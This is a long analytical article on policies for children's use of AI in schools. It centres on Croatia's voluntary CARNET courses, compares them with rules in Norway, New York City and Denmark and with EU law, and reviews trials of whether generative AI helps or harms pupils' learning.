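The activity has no minimum class size. Teachers can shorten the 35 hours, pick only some of the content, mix pupils of different ages or work the material into another subject. They can also run the activity below fifth grade, where CARNET suggests that they demonstrate the tools themselves and focus on responsible use. Fifth- and sixth-graders normally get no mark, because the course's assessment chapter applies only where a school formally turns the activity into an elective.

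All this makes it easy for a school to start, but it also makes the uptake figures hard to interpret, because a school that "taught the course" may have given 35 lessons or only a handful.

### How many pupils the courses reach

In the 2025/26 school year, the voluntary programme's second, 121 primary and 84 secondary schools taught the courses, Poslovni dnevnik reported. These 205 schools were about 16 percent of Croatia's roughly 1,300 primary and secondary schools, a total that does not count small branch schools separately.

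The share of pupils is much smaller, at about 2 percent. In its note to the Council of the European Union, Croatia reported 240 schools, more than 400 teachers and nearly 5,200 pupils, or about 22 pupils per school. Each Croatian year group has around 40,000 children, so the six grades that the courses covered at the time had about 240,000 pupils. These population figures are approximate, but the share would still be small after any plausible correction.

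It is unclear why one count is 205 schools and the other 240. The larger figure may include every school that has joined since 2024. It may also include schools where nobody teaches the course, since CARNET allows staff to join BrAIn only for its other activities. But the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports that 240 schools are actively teaching the courses, so at least one source is imprecise about what the figure counts.

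Vocational schools provide the best evidence of growth. In 2024/25, 68 teachers in 53 of these schools taught 1,018 pupils, according to Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training. A year later, 110 teachers taught 1,555 pupils in 60 schools, Dobrić reported in *BrAIn*. The number of schools rose by 13 percent and pupils by 53 percent, so most of the growth came from schools that already offered the courses or from larger groups at new ones.

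### What pupils learn at each age

Fifth-graders start with AI they already know, such as YouTube and TikTok recommendations and AI in video games. CARNET also suggests robot vacuum cleaners, automatic subtitles and spelling correction as examples. Pupils compare human and artificial intelligence, learn what an algorithm and a prompt are, and practise checking a generated text against a textbook. They also discuss why they should not type personal data into a chatbot and whether they may use AI to do their homework.

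In sixth grade, pupils move on to where AI tools get their data and how a program learns from it. They look for stereotypes in generated texts, learn to recognise phishing messages, and practise stating which parts of a piece of work are their own and which came from a tool.

Secondary-school pupils study in more detail how models work and how their data can bias the results. For the last two years, CARNET lists fairly technical topics, including large language models, AI agents and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Pupils also compare model cards, short documents that describe what an AI system is for and where it fails. According to Bug.hr, the courses also cover identity theft, security checks of AI tools and ways to keep one's own data out of a model's training. Pupils also learn to spot disinformation and to disclose when they have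 used AI.

In the third-year course, pupils design a digital solution to a problem around them. They analyse the problem, choose a way of using AI, test whether the result works, and record how they made it and what its limits are. They must also justify using AI for that problem at all. A group might build a tool that sorts answers to a school survey and find that a spreadsheet would have worked as well.

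CARNET's courses combine learning about AI with learning with AI from grade 5. Fifth-graders use ready-made prompts, with a teacher's help, to generate simple texts or pictures. Sixth-graders change the prompts, use AI tools on school tasks, and use AI translators and text readers on their own. Teachers choose what to include, so a school could teach only the lessons about AI, but using AI tools is a normal part of the course.

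### A sixth-grade lesson on good and bad data

Outcome A.6.2 of the sixth-grade course is that pupils recognise the importance of data in AI tools. CARNET suggests an exercise in which pupils train a program to recognise pictures of fruit and vegetables, once with good data and once with bad. Pupils could use Teachable Machine, a free Google website on CARNET's list of tools.

The class first collects pictures and sorts them into groups, such as tomatoes and peppers. The program looks for patterns that separate the groups, and pupils then test it on new pictures. Next they retrain it on a poor set, for example one in which every tomato is red and every pepper is green. The program may learn to separate the pictures only by colour and so label a red pepper a tomato. Pupils have to work out what went wrong, add red peppers and green tomatoes, and try again. They can also change only the number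 of pictures to see how much that matters.

Afterwards, pupils should be able to explain how AI "learns" from data and how the amount and quality of the data affect the result. It's a good exercise because the mistake is easy to see and the pupils caused it themselves. The same mechanism causes the more serious biases they study in secondary school, such as a face-recognition system that works badly for people who rarely appeared in its training pictures.

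The exercise also needs no generative AI, so New York's moratorium would not prohibit it. Outcome A.6.3, under which the same pupils adapt prompts and use AI tools for schoolwork, would conflict with the moratorium.

### The tools, and who gives consent

For grades 5 and 6, CARNET recommends 19 tools, all free when it wrote the course in August 2025. Some are games about machine learning. In Quick, Draw the computer guesses what a child is drawing, and in AI for Oceans pupils train a program and see how data changes its results. Others are general-purpose products that adults use at work, such as the AI search engine Perplexity and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The list also includes Photomath, which solves a maths problem that the pupil photographs, and so can do the step that Samuels, New York's chancellor, wants eighth-graders to struggle through.

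CARNET attached age conditions to only three of the tools. Pupils under 13 can use Flint, a personalised tutor, after registration. Pupils under 16 need consent from the teacher or the school to use the chatbot services Mizou and SchoolAI, and they must be supervised when using Mizou. Nearly every pupil in these grades is under 13, so the conditions apply to almost all of them. It is odd that consent comes from the people who chose the tool rather than from parents, particularly as the same course teaches sixth-graders about age limits and parental consent.

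Other Croatian advice has been more cautious. *Umjetna inteligencija u obrazovanju* (2024), a handbook for educators by Kralj and colleagues that CARNET cites in the course, says teachers could use part of one chapter directly with children, but only if the children are over 13 and supervised. CARNET became more careful in April 2026, when it issued a separate overview of AI tools for teachers and stressed that inclusion was not an official endorsement.

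BrAIn does not pay for pupil licences or extra school equipment. Teachers can get Microsoft 365 Copilot through the project, but they have to choose tools for their pupils that are free or that the school already has. The tools 11-year-olds use in the course therefore vary from class to class, and a teacher who worries about consent can use only the drawing games.

Many pupils already use AI outside the course. CARNET's *Digital technologies and artificial intelligence are increasingly present in education* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,913 pupils in 46 schools, which CARNET and the Croatian Catholic University carried out between January and May 2025. About 26 percent of primary pupils and 40 to 50 percent of secondary pupils used AI tools for learning almost every day. They mostly used chatbots, to look things up, get explanations and get help with assignments. The schools were taking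 part in BrAIn and may have been more interested in technology than most, so the national figures could be lower. However, use has probably grown since the survey.

CARNET is also building a chatbot, the Virtual Learning Assistant, which was in final testing in May 2026. Pupils will be able to ask it questions in Croatian, by text or voice, at any time. This tool does require parental consent, and Croatia told the Council of the European Union that it would not share sensitive data such as grades. However, according to Dobrić, a related part of the project that recommends learning materials draws on the e-Diary, the electronic class register. How CARNET keeps the two separate will matter to parents deciding whether to consent.

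### Guidelines without an age limit

CARNET's guidelines on using AI in teaching apply to all primary and secondary schools, whether or not they offer the course. Cedefop dates the guidelines to February 2026, but CARNET announced them on 22 April, in *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education Published* (2026). CARNET described them as a "living document" that it would update regularly. It wrote them with the Croatian Catholic University and a commission on the ethical use of digital technology.

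The guidelines' main rule is that teachers should use AI only where it clearly adds educational value. Cedefop's examples are planning lessons, supporting projects and research, giving feedback, and helping pupils with disabilities through tools such as speech-to-text. The guidelines also allow AI for practising basic skills, the area where Norway's government most wants to keep it away from young children. Teachers may use AI to help write tests and comment on answers, but they must make the final evaluation themselves. The risks CARNET identified include biased results, large-scale data collection, cheating, over-reliance and weaker critical thinking.

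Neither Cedefop's summary nor CARNET's announcement mentions a minimum age. The guidelines limit AI use by purpose, so teachers apply the same test to eight-year-olds and 17-year-olds. This suits teachers who know their class and the tools well, but others will find "clear educational value" hard to judge, especially when the company selling a tool supplies most of the information about it. The guidelines are also softer than Croatia suggested when it called them its "first official regulatory instrument" for AI in classrooms.

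The courses therefore depend heavily on teacher training. During the pilot, CARNET required each participating teacher to attend at least one webinar or workshop, on subjects such as classroom tools and the ethics of AI. One session is not much preparation for a 35-hour course, particularly for a teacher from another field. CARNET has since added more workshops, a community of practice and a five-part online course, described in its *Instructions for participants of the e-course “Artificial Intelligence in Education”*. By the time the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reported 2,028 participants in a webinar series in which teachers train other teachers, CARNET had held 27 of its 70 planned training activities.

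### The case for teaching it, and the trouble with leaving it optional

Juraj Bilić, who heads BrAIn and is CARNET's assistant director for AI, made the main argument for the courses when the last one came out. He said that children and young people already use AI, so "we cannot leave education about it to chance". He wanted pupils to learn to use the tools, but also to think critically about the results, recognise risks and protect their data.

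The survey supports his starting point. If a quarter of primary pupils in such schools use a chatbot almost daily, Buery's worry about children using AI at home without being taught about it applies in Croatia too. Bilić's argument also doesn't depend on AI being good for learning, since someone who thought chatbots only harmed children could still want a teacher to explain how chatbots fail.

This argument depends on the lessons working, and the evidence on that is separate. It also supports learning about AI much more strongly than learning with AI. Children who already use chatbots at home should be taught how chatbots make things up, but their home use is a weak reason to have 11-year-olds generate more texts at school, unless practice with a teacher improves what they do alone.

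The optional format is a bigger problem for Bilić. About 2 percent of pupils take a course, and whether a child learns about AI is left almost to chance, since it depends on a willing teacher, a head who agrees and the child's interest in staying for an extra lesson. The pupils who sign up are also likely to be the curious ones, as a child who copies every answer from a chatbot has little reason to join a course that discusses whether this is wrong. Bilić seemed aware of the problem, since he said it was important that as many schools and teachers as possible take up the opportunity.

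CARNET could reply that a compulsory subject would have needed thousands of trained teachers whom Croatia did not have in 2024, and that volunteers are the right people to test a new course. That is a good argument for a pilot, but it becomes weaker each year, and CARNET has set no date for making any part of the courses compulsory. As a compromise, teachers are already allowed to move single topics into ordinary subjects. A history teacher could have a whole class check a chatbot's account of a battle, which would reach pupils who never sign up for the optional courses.

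In the feedback Dobrić reports, teachers named lack of time as a key challenge and asked for more training, materials and examples of good practice. The European Social Fund Plus co-finances the project's budget of 15,993,222 euros, but CARNET told teachers that none of this money pays for teaching the course. It funds research, training, the virtual assistant and cybersecurity, among other things, so dividing the total by the number of pupils would give a poor estimate of what a lesson costs.

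CARNET also gives teachers no points toward promotion, only a certificate on request. When teachers asked whether the lessons would count as normal workload or extra teaching, it answered that extracurricular activities are part of their duties but that school heads must count the hours under the ministry's rules. Two teachers giving the same course could therefore get different credit for it. Teachers can shorten the course, which reduces their workload somewhat but gives pupils less teaching.

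Parents in the CARNET survey were more cautious about AI than about digital technology in general. They feared over-reliance and a loss of critical thinking, but also saw some promise in personalised help. Some pupils and teachers also mentioned superficial learning and poorer concentration. The minister of education, Radovan Fuchs, responded to the results with a general call for a strategic and thoughtful approach.

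The courses address dependence directly. Fifth-graders can keep a diary of their activities to compare time online with time outdoors and with friends, and third-year secondary pupils compare what they produce alone with what they produce with AI. The second exercise is particularly useful because it can show pupils that the AI version is better written but that they cannot explain it. But CARNET also wants pupils in grades 5 and 6 to use AI tools actively to support their learning, and a worried parent could fairly object that the course creates some of the habit it warns about. The project has not measured whether the warning or the habit has more effect.

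### What the evaluations measured

The pilot evaluation consists mainly of opinions. Cedefop reported that three-quarters of the vocational-school teachers surveyed rated their pupils' interest as high or exceptional, and that over 90 percent planned to continue the following year. These teachers had volunteered, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. The rise from 68 to 110 vocational teachers is better evidence, because teachers who thought the course was a waste of time would probably not have recommended it to colleagues.

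In April 2025, 135 pupils from 16 vocational schools, about 13 percent of the vocational pupils in the pilot, also answered a survey. They liked the practical work, the relaxed atmosphere and the discussions of ethics, and most thought the subject useful for their future jobs. Some did not see how it related to their trade, or worried that AI would replace them. The survey covered only secondary-school pupils, so it does not show how the course works for 11-year-olds, for whom it did not yet exist.

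CARNET also ran action research, in which 28 teachers observed their own lessons and proposed changes. In response, CARNET revised the content and wrote the overview of tools that teachers had requested. This is a sensible way to improve a course, but teachers' observations of their own classes cannot show that pupils learned more than they would have without the course.

None of these studies tested whether pupils became better at spotting a false answer, protecting their data or doing without AI when they should. The project's largest study, which runs until 2029, may show how pupils' digital habits and well-being change. But a simple comparison between pupils who took the course and those who did not would be misleading, because pupils chose whether to take it. CARNET could get a much clearer answer by drawing lots among schools that have yet to join, letting half start a year later, and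 giving pupils in both halves the same chatbot answers to check.

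## How far the three policies conflict

Only New York City's policy is mandatory for schools. Norway's government gave advice, and Croatia's CARNET wrote optional courses. Norway and New York limit pupils' use of AI, while Croatia mainly offers lessons about it.

| | Norway | New York City | Croatia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy regulates | Use at school | Use at school | Instruction, which includes some use; separate guidelines cover use in all schools |
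| Grades | 1 to 7: mainly no access; 8 to 10: gradual use; upper secondary: appropriate use | 2-K to 8: no use; 9 to 12: limited use | Courses from grade 5; guidelines for every grade |
| Binding force | Advisory | Binding on all district schools | Courses voluntary for schools and pupils |
| Duration | No end date | 2026–27 school year | No end date, but project support stops in September 2029 |
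| Exceptions | Pupils who need AI tools, plus the word "mainly" | Assistive technology and tools for English learners; career courses in high school | None needed; a few recommended tools have age conditions |
| Teachers' own use | Not covered by the three requirements | Planning and translation allowed; grading and monitoring forbidden | Allowed, but teachers make the final evaluation |
| Lessons about AI | None specified for grades 1 to 7 | None specified below grade 9, then two 45-minute modules | Up to 35 hours a year where a school offers the course |

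New York's binding rule is the only one of the three policies that ends after a year. Croatia's courses reach only about 2 percent of pupils in the grades they cover, although its policy looks the most generous. A typical Croatian 12-year-old therefore gets no more lessons about AI from the policy than a 12-year-old in New York gets from the moratorium.

### The same essay in Oslo, Queens and Zagreb

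Three hypothetical girls, born in June 2014, live in Oslo, Zagreb and Queens. In the autumn of 2026 they are 12. The girls in Oslo and Queens are in seventh grade, but the girl in Zagreb is in sixth because Croatian children with summer birthdays start school a year later. Each has to write an essay on whether her city should close its centre to cars and wants a chatbot to help with the outline.

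In Oslo, the school should normally not give the girl a chatbot. The advice applies only "mainly", so her teacher could still make an exception for this lesson, and if she needs an AI-based tool because of a reading difficulty, she keeps it. Homework is less clear. The government's text covers the access that schools provide, but Elster said the aim was to shield the youngest pupils from using AI themselves in schoolwork. Digital Watch's *Norway restricts generative AI use in primary schools* also described a general rule against using it for schoolwork. A teacher who read the advice that way could tell the girl not to use a chatbot at home either, and the government leaves that decision to the school.

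In Queens, neither the teacher nor the principal can let her use a chatbot in class. The teacher may use an approved tool to prepare the lesson on outlines. It is unclear whether the teacher may also show a chatbot on the classroom screen and discuss its outline with the whole class. New York City Public Schools allow teachers to use computers and smart boards with a whole class, but that permission comes from the screen-time rules, not the moratorium.

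The rules for after-school help are also unsettled. Community organisations that teach in school buildings during school hours must follow the moratorium, but the city is to issue separate guidance for after-school programmes. That guidance will determine whether a homework club can use a chatbot. At home, parents decide whether their children use one.

In Zagreb, the answer depends on whether her school offers the AI course and whether she joined it. If she did, she would normally be able to get help with an outline, since sixth-graders in the course adapt prompts and use AI on school tasks. She would also learn to state which parts of the essay were her own. More probably she is not in the course, and her Croatian teacher has to judge whether a chatbot clearly adds educational value to this exercise. If the teacher decided against it, she would be in much the same position as the girl in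 Queens.

If the rules of 2026 still apply in the autumn of 2030, when the girls are 16, the one in Oslo will have just started upper secondary school, where pupils should learn to use AI appropriately. Her teacher can let her ask a chatbot to criticise her essay draft, or forbid it for that essay because the class is practising argument. The girl in Zagreb will be in her second year of secondary school. She may be able to choose the elective, but otherwise the same test of educational value will apply as when she was 12.

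The girl in Queens, now in eleventh grade, has to take the two AI literacy modules. She can use generative AI on the essay at school only if her class is in a pilot or a career course requires it. If the class uses Quill, she gets 15 minutes a week of help with reading and evidence. The pilots have room for 50,000 pupils, and figures from the NYC Mayor's Office imply that the city has about 300,000 in high school, so at most one in six can take part.

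The policies of New York and Norway, which the headlines paired, therefore differ by the time pupils are 16. Norway's government wants pupils of that age to practise using AI, as CARNET does, while New York still keeps it out of most of their lessons. A 16-year-old in Queens could easily have less access to AI at school than a 14-year-old in Oslo whose teachers have completed their training.

### Denmark's combination of lessons and waiting

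The three policies conflict less than they appear to, because Norway and New York limit learning with AI, while Croatia offers a course about AI. Norway and New York could teach ten-year-olds about AI without changing their limits. The policies conflict directly over the part of the Croatian course in which children aged 11 to 13 use generative tools themselves.

Denmark has combined the two approaches. On 25 November 2026, its Agency for Education and Quality issued guidelines that teaching in grades 1 to 9 should normally not use generative AI. Pupils should gain a basic understanding of the technology from grades 4 to 6. They should start using it in grade 7 at the earliest, and only when it helps them learn the subject, Jyllands-Posten reported.

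Denmark's education minister, Magnus Heunicke, gave much the same reason as Nordtun, that children must learn the basic skills without help from chatbots. But his agency, unlike Nordtun, also named the grades in which lessons about AI should begin.

Denmark's age limit is the same as Norway's, although the grade numbers differ. Danish children normally start grade 1 in the year they turn seven and Norwegian children in the year they turn six, so Danish seventh-graders and Norwegian eighth-graders are both in the year they turn 13. In either country, the girl with the essay would have to wait one more school year.

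The ministry had considered a later start. A few days before the guidelines came out, Politiken's *Undervisningsministeriet var klar med strikse ai-rammer for folkeskolen, men blev bremset* (2026) reported that officials had prepared rules that would have kept AI out of teaching until grade 8. The rules were due to take effect in September but were shelved. Danish eighth-graders turn 14 during the calendar year in which they start the grade, as New York's ninth-graders do, so the plan would have matched New York's age limit. The technology industry was meanwhile lobbying for pupils to use AI from grade 4. The final guidelines fall between the two positions, but that doesn't establish that the lobbying changed the limit.

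Denmark, like Norway and New York, had recently been more permissive. *Denmark* (2025), published almost exactly a year before by Eurydice, the EU's education information network, described the agency's earlier recommendations. These were meant to encourage schools to use generative AI to support learning and to teach pupils to reflect on it critically.

The guidelines show that a government can adopt both ideas in one document, but they are too recent to tell whether schools can carry them out. They are not a ban, and under Danish law each school's board approves teaching materials. The two parts could also easily get mixed up in practice, since a fourth-grade teacher explaining chatbots may be tempted to open one, and the pupils may want to try it.

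In Denmark, too, the argument continues after pupils are old enough to use AI. B.T.'s *Regeringen vil bremse AI-brug i gymnasiet med strakspakke* (2026) reported that Heunicke announced an emergency package in June 2026 to curb AI in upper secondary school. He thought pupils were using it very inappropriately in some exams, and he wanted to rethink both homework and final exams. In August, an organisation of upper secondary pupils complained that the rules were unclear, according to B.T.'s *Gymnasieelever ser gråzoner ved AI og inviterer minister til møde* (2026). It also thought pupils lacked good teaching in AI, both as a tool and as a subject. A Danish 16-year-old may therefore be old enough to use AI but still have to do without it in some assignments.

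### What the authorities really disagree about

Three disagreements remain after the Danish example, and better labels will not resolve them: the age at which using AI becomes worthwhile, who has to prove benefit or harm, and whether a child can understand AI without using it.

The age limits are closer than the headlines suggest. Croatian pupils can start using generative tools in the course at about 11. Pupils can start in the year they turn 13 in Norway and Denmark, and in the year they turn 14 in New York. According to The Decoder, Japan's 2023 guidelines advised special caution with children under 13. The dispute is thus mostly about what children between 11 and 14 should do, although Croatia's general guidelines set no minimum age.

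None of these governments has shown that learning with AI becomes safer at exactly 13 or 14. The limits in Norway, Denmark and New York follow the divisions between school stages. Thirteen is also a familiar age in privacy law, since the American rule on collecting children's data online covers those under 13. But a child's privacy and ability to write an essay are different matters, and there is no obvious reason to use the same age limit for both.

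A rule could instead depend on what the pupil is learning. Judy Robertson, a professor of digital learning at the University of Edinburgh, told a schools conference that AI made too many mistakes for children to rely on it when they first met critical concepts, Tes reported. She saw many possible benefits elsewhere in education. Under such a rule, a 16-year-old starting calculus might have to put the chatbot away, while a 12-year-old could use one to practise French words she already knew. This makes more educational sense than an age limit, but a head teacher would find it much harder to enforce. Robertson's argument also weakens as models make fewer mistakes, whereas the argument that children need to do the work themselves still applies, because even a chatbot that is always right can write a pupil's whole essay.

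Mamdani and Støre both restricted AI use, but they gave different reasons. Støre said that research already showed a danger in uncritical use, while Mamdani said that he had yet to see independent evidence of a benefit. A good trial showing that a supervised tutor helped ten-year-olds to write would provide the evidence Mamdani asked for. Støre could accept that result and still keep his advice, because he objected to uncritical use, which the trial would not have tested.

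Fairplay puts the burden of proof on the companies, and New York has promised something similar. The city said it would review all school technology, including evidence of its effect on teaching, and bar tools that are not critical to learning. However, its existing approval process checks only data privacy and security. The school system has committed to building the capacity to judge bias and educational effectiveness too, but until it does, a company can pass the review without showing that its product helps pupils learn. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the city's main teachers' union, complained that the AI policy "leaves many questions unanswered", including how the department would make sure the software it bought had adequate safeguards.

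In Croatia and Denmark, teachers bear most of the burden of deciding whether a tool helps in their subject, and price can easily influence that decision. New York forbids schools to accept free software that companies would otherwise charge for, which removes one way for untested products to enter classrooms. CARNET's choice of free tools is understandable on a tight budget, but a free product may become expensive for a school if teachers build their lessons around it and the company starts charging.

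The demand for proof also applies to lessons about AI. Neither CARNET nor New York waited for a trial showing that its lessons make pupils better at judging a chatbot's answers. A lower standard is reasonable for a lesson without a chatbot, since the worst likely result is a wasted hour. It is harder to defend for a course in which 11-year-olds use the tools, because the pupils are exposed to any risks of using them.

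Croatia differs most clearly from the others on how pupils should come to understand AI. Nordtun thinks that young children can learn about AI without using it, and the Danish guidelines assume the same for grades 4 to 6. New York applies a version of this idea to teenagers, with modules meant to help them think critically about AI before they begin to rely on it. Croatia's CARNET has pupils learn partly by doing, from fifth grade onward.

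Teachers can teach a good deal about chatbots on paper. A teacher could print three chatbot answers about a local castle, one with an invented date, and have the class check them against a book. Pupils would learn that a confident paragraph can be false. They would not see how rephrasing the question changes the answer, or notice how tempting it is to stop checking after four correct answers. A teacher could show the effect of rephrasing on a shared screen. The temptation is harder to demonstrate, and it is probably the more important lesson for a child who will be alone with a chatbot that evening.

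Whether practice is necessary also depends on what AI literacy means. At least 37 American states have issued guidance on AI in schools, but, as Lahiri pointed out, they share no definition of AI literacy. If it means being able to explain why a chatbot makes things up, pupils may be able to learn it on paper. If it includes getting a useful answer from a chatbot, they will have to practise with one at some point, as they do with a search engine. Two school systems could both report success because they had tested different skills.

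### Why European law does not settle it

The EU cannot simply choose between these approaches, because its treaties leave the content of teaching to the member states. The AI Act regulates AI systems as products, along with the organisations that provide or deploy them. It treats four uses in education as high-risk: deciding on admission, evaluating what pupils have learned, assessing what level of education suits them, and watching for cheating in tests. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. New York is stricter on grading and placement, because its schools may not use AI for either.

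The Next Web reported that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. New York's moratorium will have expired by then unless the city renews it. Even once the duties apply, the Act will not determine whether pupils may ask a chatbot for help with homework.

The Next Web's distinction between AI used on pupils and AI used by them is a good guide but slightly too simple. The Act's category for evaluating learning also covers systems that use the results to steer a pupil's learning. A maths tutoring program that tests a child and then chooses her next exercises could therefore be high-risk, even though she uses it herself. An ordinary chatbot that suggests an essay outline would normally fall outside that category.

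As the EU adopted it, Article 4 of the Act requires providers and deployers of AI to ensure the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate the systems on their behalf. KL, the Danish municipalities' association, explained it to its members in the same way in *Fem eksempler på arbejdet med AI-færdigheder for personale i grundskolen* (2025), a catalogue of training for school employees. Pupils who use a chatbot for their own essays are not operating it for the school, so the requirement does not cover them. The Next Web was therefore mistaken in writing that Article 4 made New York's high-school modules "a requirement Europe wrote first", and so was Lahiri, who made nearly the same comparison.

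In November 2025 the European Commission proposed softening Article 4 by replacing employers' direct duty with a requirement that member states and the Commission encourage such training. The Next Web and Lahiri still described the duty as binding in September 2026. The difference matters to schools as employers, but neither wording would give a 16-year-old in Zagreb a right to lessons. Of the three policies, Norway's comes closest to Article 4, because it requires teachers in grades 8 to 10 to acquire the necessary competence before their pupils get access.

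Other European rules affect which tools a school can choose. According to Cedefop, a Danish guide of January 2026 covered data protection, copyright and transparency. These rules can exclude a chatbot that handles children's data badly, but a teacher cannot use them to judge whether a lawful one would improve an essay. In May 2026, EU education ministers also adopted a statement on teachers and AI, the Council of the EU's *Rådets konklusioner om lærere i en tid med kunstig intelligens (AI)* (2026), but such conclusions do not bind schools.

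Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its market law through the European Economic Area. In *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025), Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance announced that the government was preparing a national law to bring in the EU's AI Act. Such a law could affect the software that Norwegian schools use to assess pupils, but it would not replace the advice on chatbots in grades 1 to 7.

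Italy shows how much freedom a member state has to set its own rules. Since October 2025, its Law 132/2025 has required parental consent before a child under 14 uses AI. Lahiri called this a second model for regulating AI in classrooms, but unlike the school policies, it also applies outside school, including to a child's phone at home.

The Italian rule determines who can consent to a student's use of an AI tool, but not whether using it is a good idea. If the girl's parents agree, her teacher still has to decide whether a chatbot's outline would help her learn to write. If they refuse or never return the form, the teacher needs another exercise for her while the rest of the class uses the tool. For some tools in the Croatian course, the teacher or the school gives consent instead, so a Croatian parent may lack the formal veto that an Italian parent has.

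## Does using generative AI weaken children's learning?

A pupil who copies a chatbot's solution can hand in better homework without practising anything. Støre's worry about skipped steps and Samuels's worry about lost struggle both assume that a tool which supplies answers improves pupils' work while reducing what they learn. Researchers can test this claim, which distinguishes performance (what a pupil can do with the tool) from learning (what the same pupil can do later without it).

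Marks for work done with AI measure only how well pupils perform with it. To measure learning, researchers have to test pupils without the tool after they have used it, and compare them with similar pupils who never had it. They should also assign the tool at random, because pupils who choose to use a chatbot may already be stronger, weaker or more hurried than the rest. A chatbot could weaken learning by replacing a pupil's own thinking, or improve it by explaining a step that the textbook left out.

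### A chatbot that answered and one that gave hints

The best-known test of whether generative AI weakens learning took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising maths among nearly 1,000 pupils. The pupils, in grades 9 to 11, practised in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

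One group had only textbooks and notes. The second also had GPT Base, which used GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers and drew on guidance from teachers.

In the practice sessions, the GPT Base group scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127 percent higher. If the textbook group had averaged 30 points out of 100, the other two would have averaged about 44 and 68.

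The pupils then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. The textbook group's average was fairly low, so 17 percent of it was a small number of points. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converted the results of 14 trials to a common scale and put this loss at 0.19 standard deviations, or about 5 points out of 100 on the exam. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A loss of 0.19 would move an average pupil from the middle of the group to below about 58 percent of the others.

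Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The result fits the claim closely, since these pupils solved more problems but learned less from them. GPT Tutor's result is harder to explain, because its users did best in practice but learned no more than pupils with a book. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that pupils may have lost interest once they realised the tutor would not give them the answers. The two chatbots differed in both the hints and the teachers' guidance, so it is unclear which of these prevented the loss.

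Giving students the answer can work better than withholding it. In the November 2026 update of Stanford University's research review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe an experiment in which 199 American college students received feedback from a chatbot on practice tasks. Those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those whom the chatbot first guided with encouragement and hints. However, these students had attempted the task before they saw the answer, so it corrected their own work, whereas Turkish pupils using GPT Base could ask for the solution before trying anything.

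Two more studies of teenagers suggest that effort matters. In England, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two passages by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. But the pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, so asking pupils whether they like these tools is a poor way to judge them. In a study of secondary pupils in China, discussed by Contractor and Reyes, the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils scored just as well.

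### Trials in which a teacher or tutor stayed in charge

Five later trials in schools tested AI under closer supervision or with tools designed for teaching. The table lists them with the Turkish trial. Results are in standard deviations unless marked as percentages. For comparison, the median effect in randomized trials of education programmes is 0.10 standard deviations.

| Trial | Pupils | Subject and length | Compared with | Result without AI |
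|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 2023 | Nearly 1,000, grades 9 to 11 | Maths, four 90-minute sessions | Textbooks and notes | Ordinary chatbot −0.19; hint-giving chatbot −0.01 |
| Nigeria, 2024 | About 800, first year of senior secondary | English, six weeks after school | No AI lessons | +0.24 in English; +0.21 on the school exam |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | 165, aged 13 to 15 | Maths, seven weeks | Written hints; human tutors | 66% right on the next topic, against 56% and 61% |
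| Sierra Leone, 2025 | 1,763, grades 7 and 8 | Maths, eight weeks | Usual lessons | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, 2024 to 2026 | Low scorers in 18 schools, grades 6 to 8 | Maths, two school years | Usual remedial lessons | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Tennessee, March 2026 | More than 6,000, grades 6 to 8 | Maths, one class period | Same software without AI | No clear overall gain a week later |

The World Bank ran after-school English classes in Nigeria in which pupils used Microsoft Copilot, powered by GPT-4. Teachers started each session with a suggested prompt, helped pupils as they worked and led a short reflection at the end, ICTworks reported. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a 2025 working paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations on the researchers' own test. But the test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, according to a fuller summary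 of the paper, and the classes taught both directly.

The gain was 0.24 for English alone and 0.21 on the school's regular end-of-term exam. The exam result is the most convincing of the three because the researchers did not design that exam around their lessons. The pupils got extra English classes along with the chatbot, so some of the gain may have come from more time with a teacher.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone, which tested AI in ordinary lessons. Teachers in 24 of 48 classes used Guided Learning, a teaching mode of the company's Gemini chatbot, in half of their weekly maths lessons. Pupils worked in pairs toward goals the teacher had set, with prompts to guide them, and then discussed the work as a class. After eight weeks they were 0.26 standard deviations ahead of pupils in the classes that had carried on as usual, enough to move an average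 pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more, so using AI this way may not close gaps between pupils.

Google was testing its own product, which is the kind of research Mamdani discounts. But it registered the trial in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. The trial's setting may be a bigger limitation than its funding. The 12 schools were in Port Loko District (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). A pupil there probably has fewer books and less individual help than one in Oslo, so a chatbot has more to add.

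Supervision was strictest in the British trial. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM Team and the maths platform Eedi report that a qualified teacher read every message from the AI tutor before a pupil saw it. Pupils received help when they got the first question in a unit wrong. Some got a written hint, and the others got a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. The human tutor could approve, edit or replace LearnLM's drafts.

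The tutors sent 76 percent of LearnLM's messages unchanged or with only a tiny change, and a later review found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Tutors most often intervened to adjust the pace, because LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. This is a weakness of AI tutors that never give the answer, and an unsupervised child would probably have ended the session.

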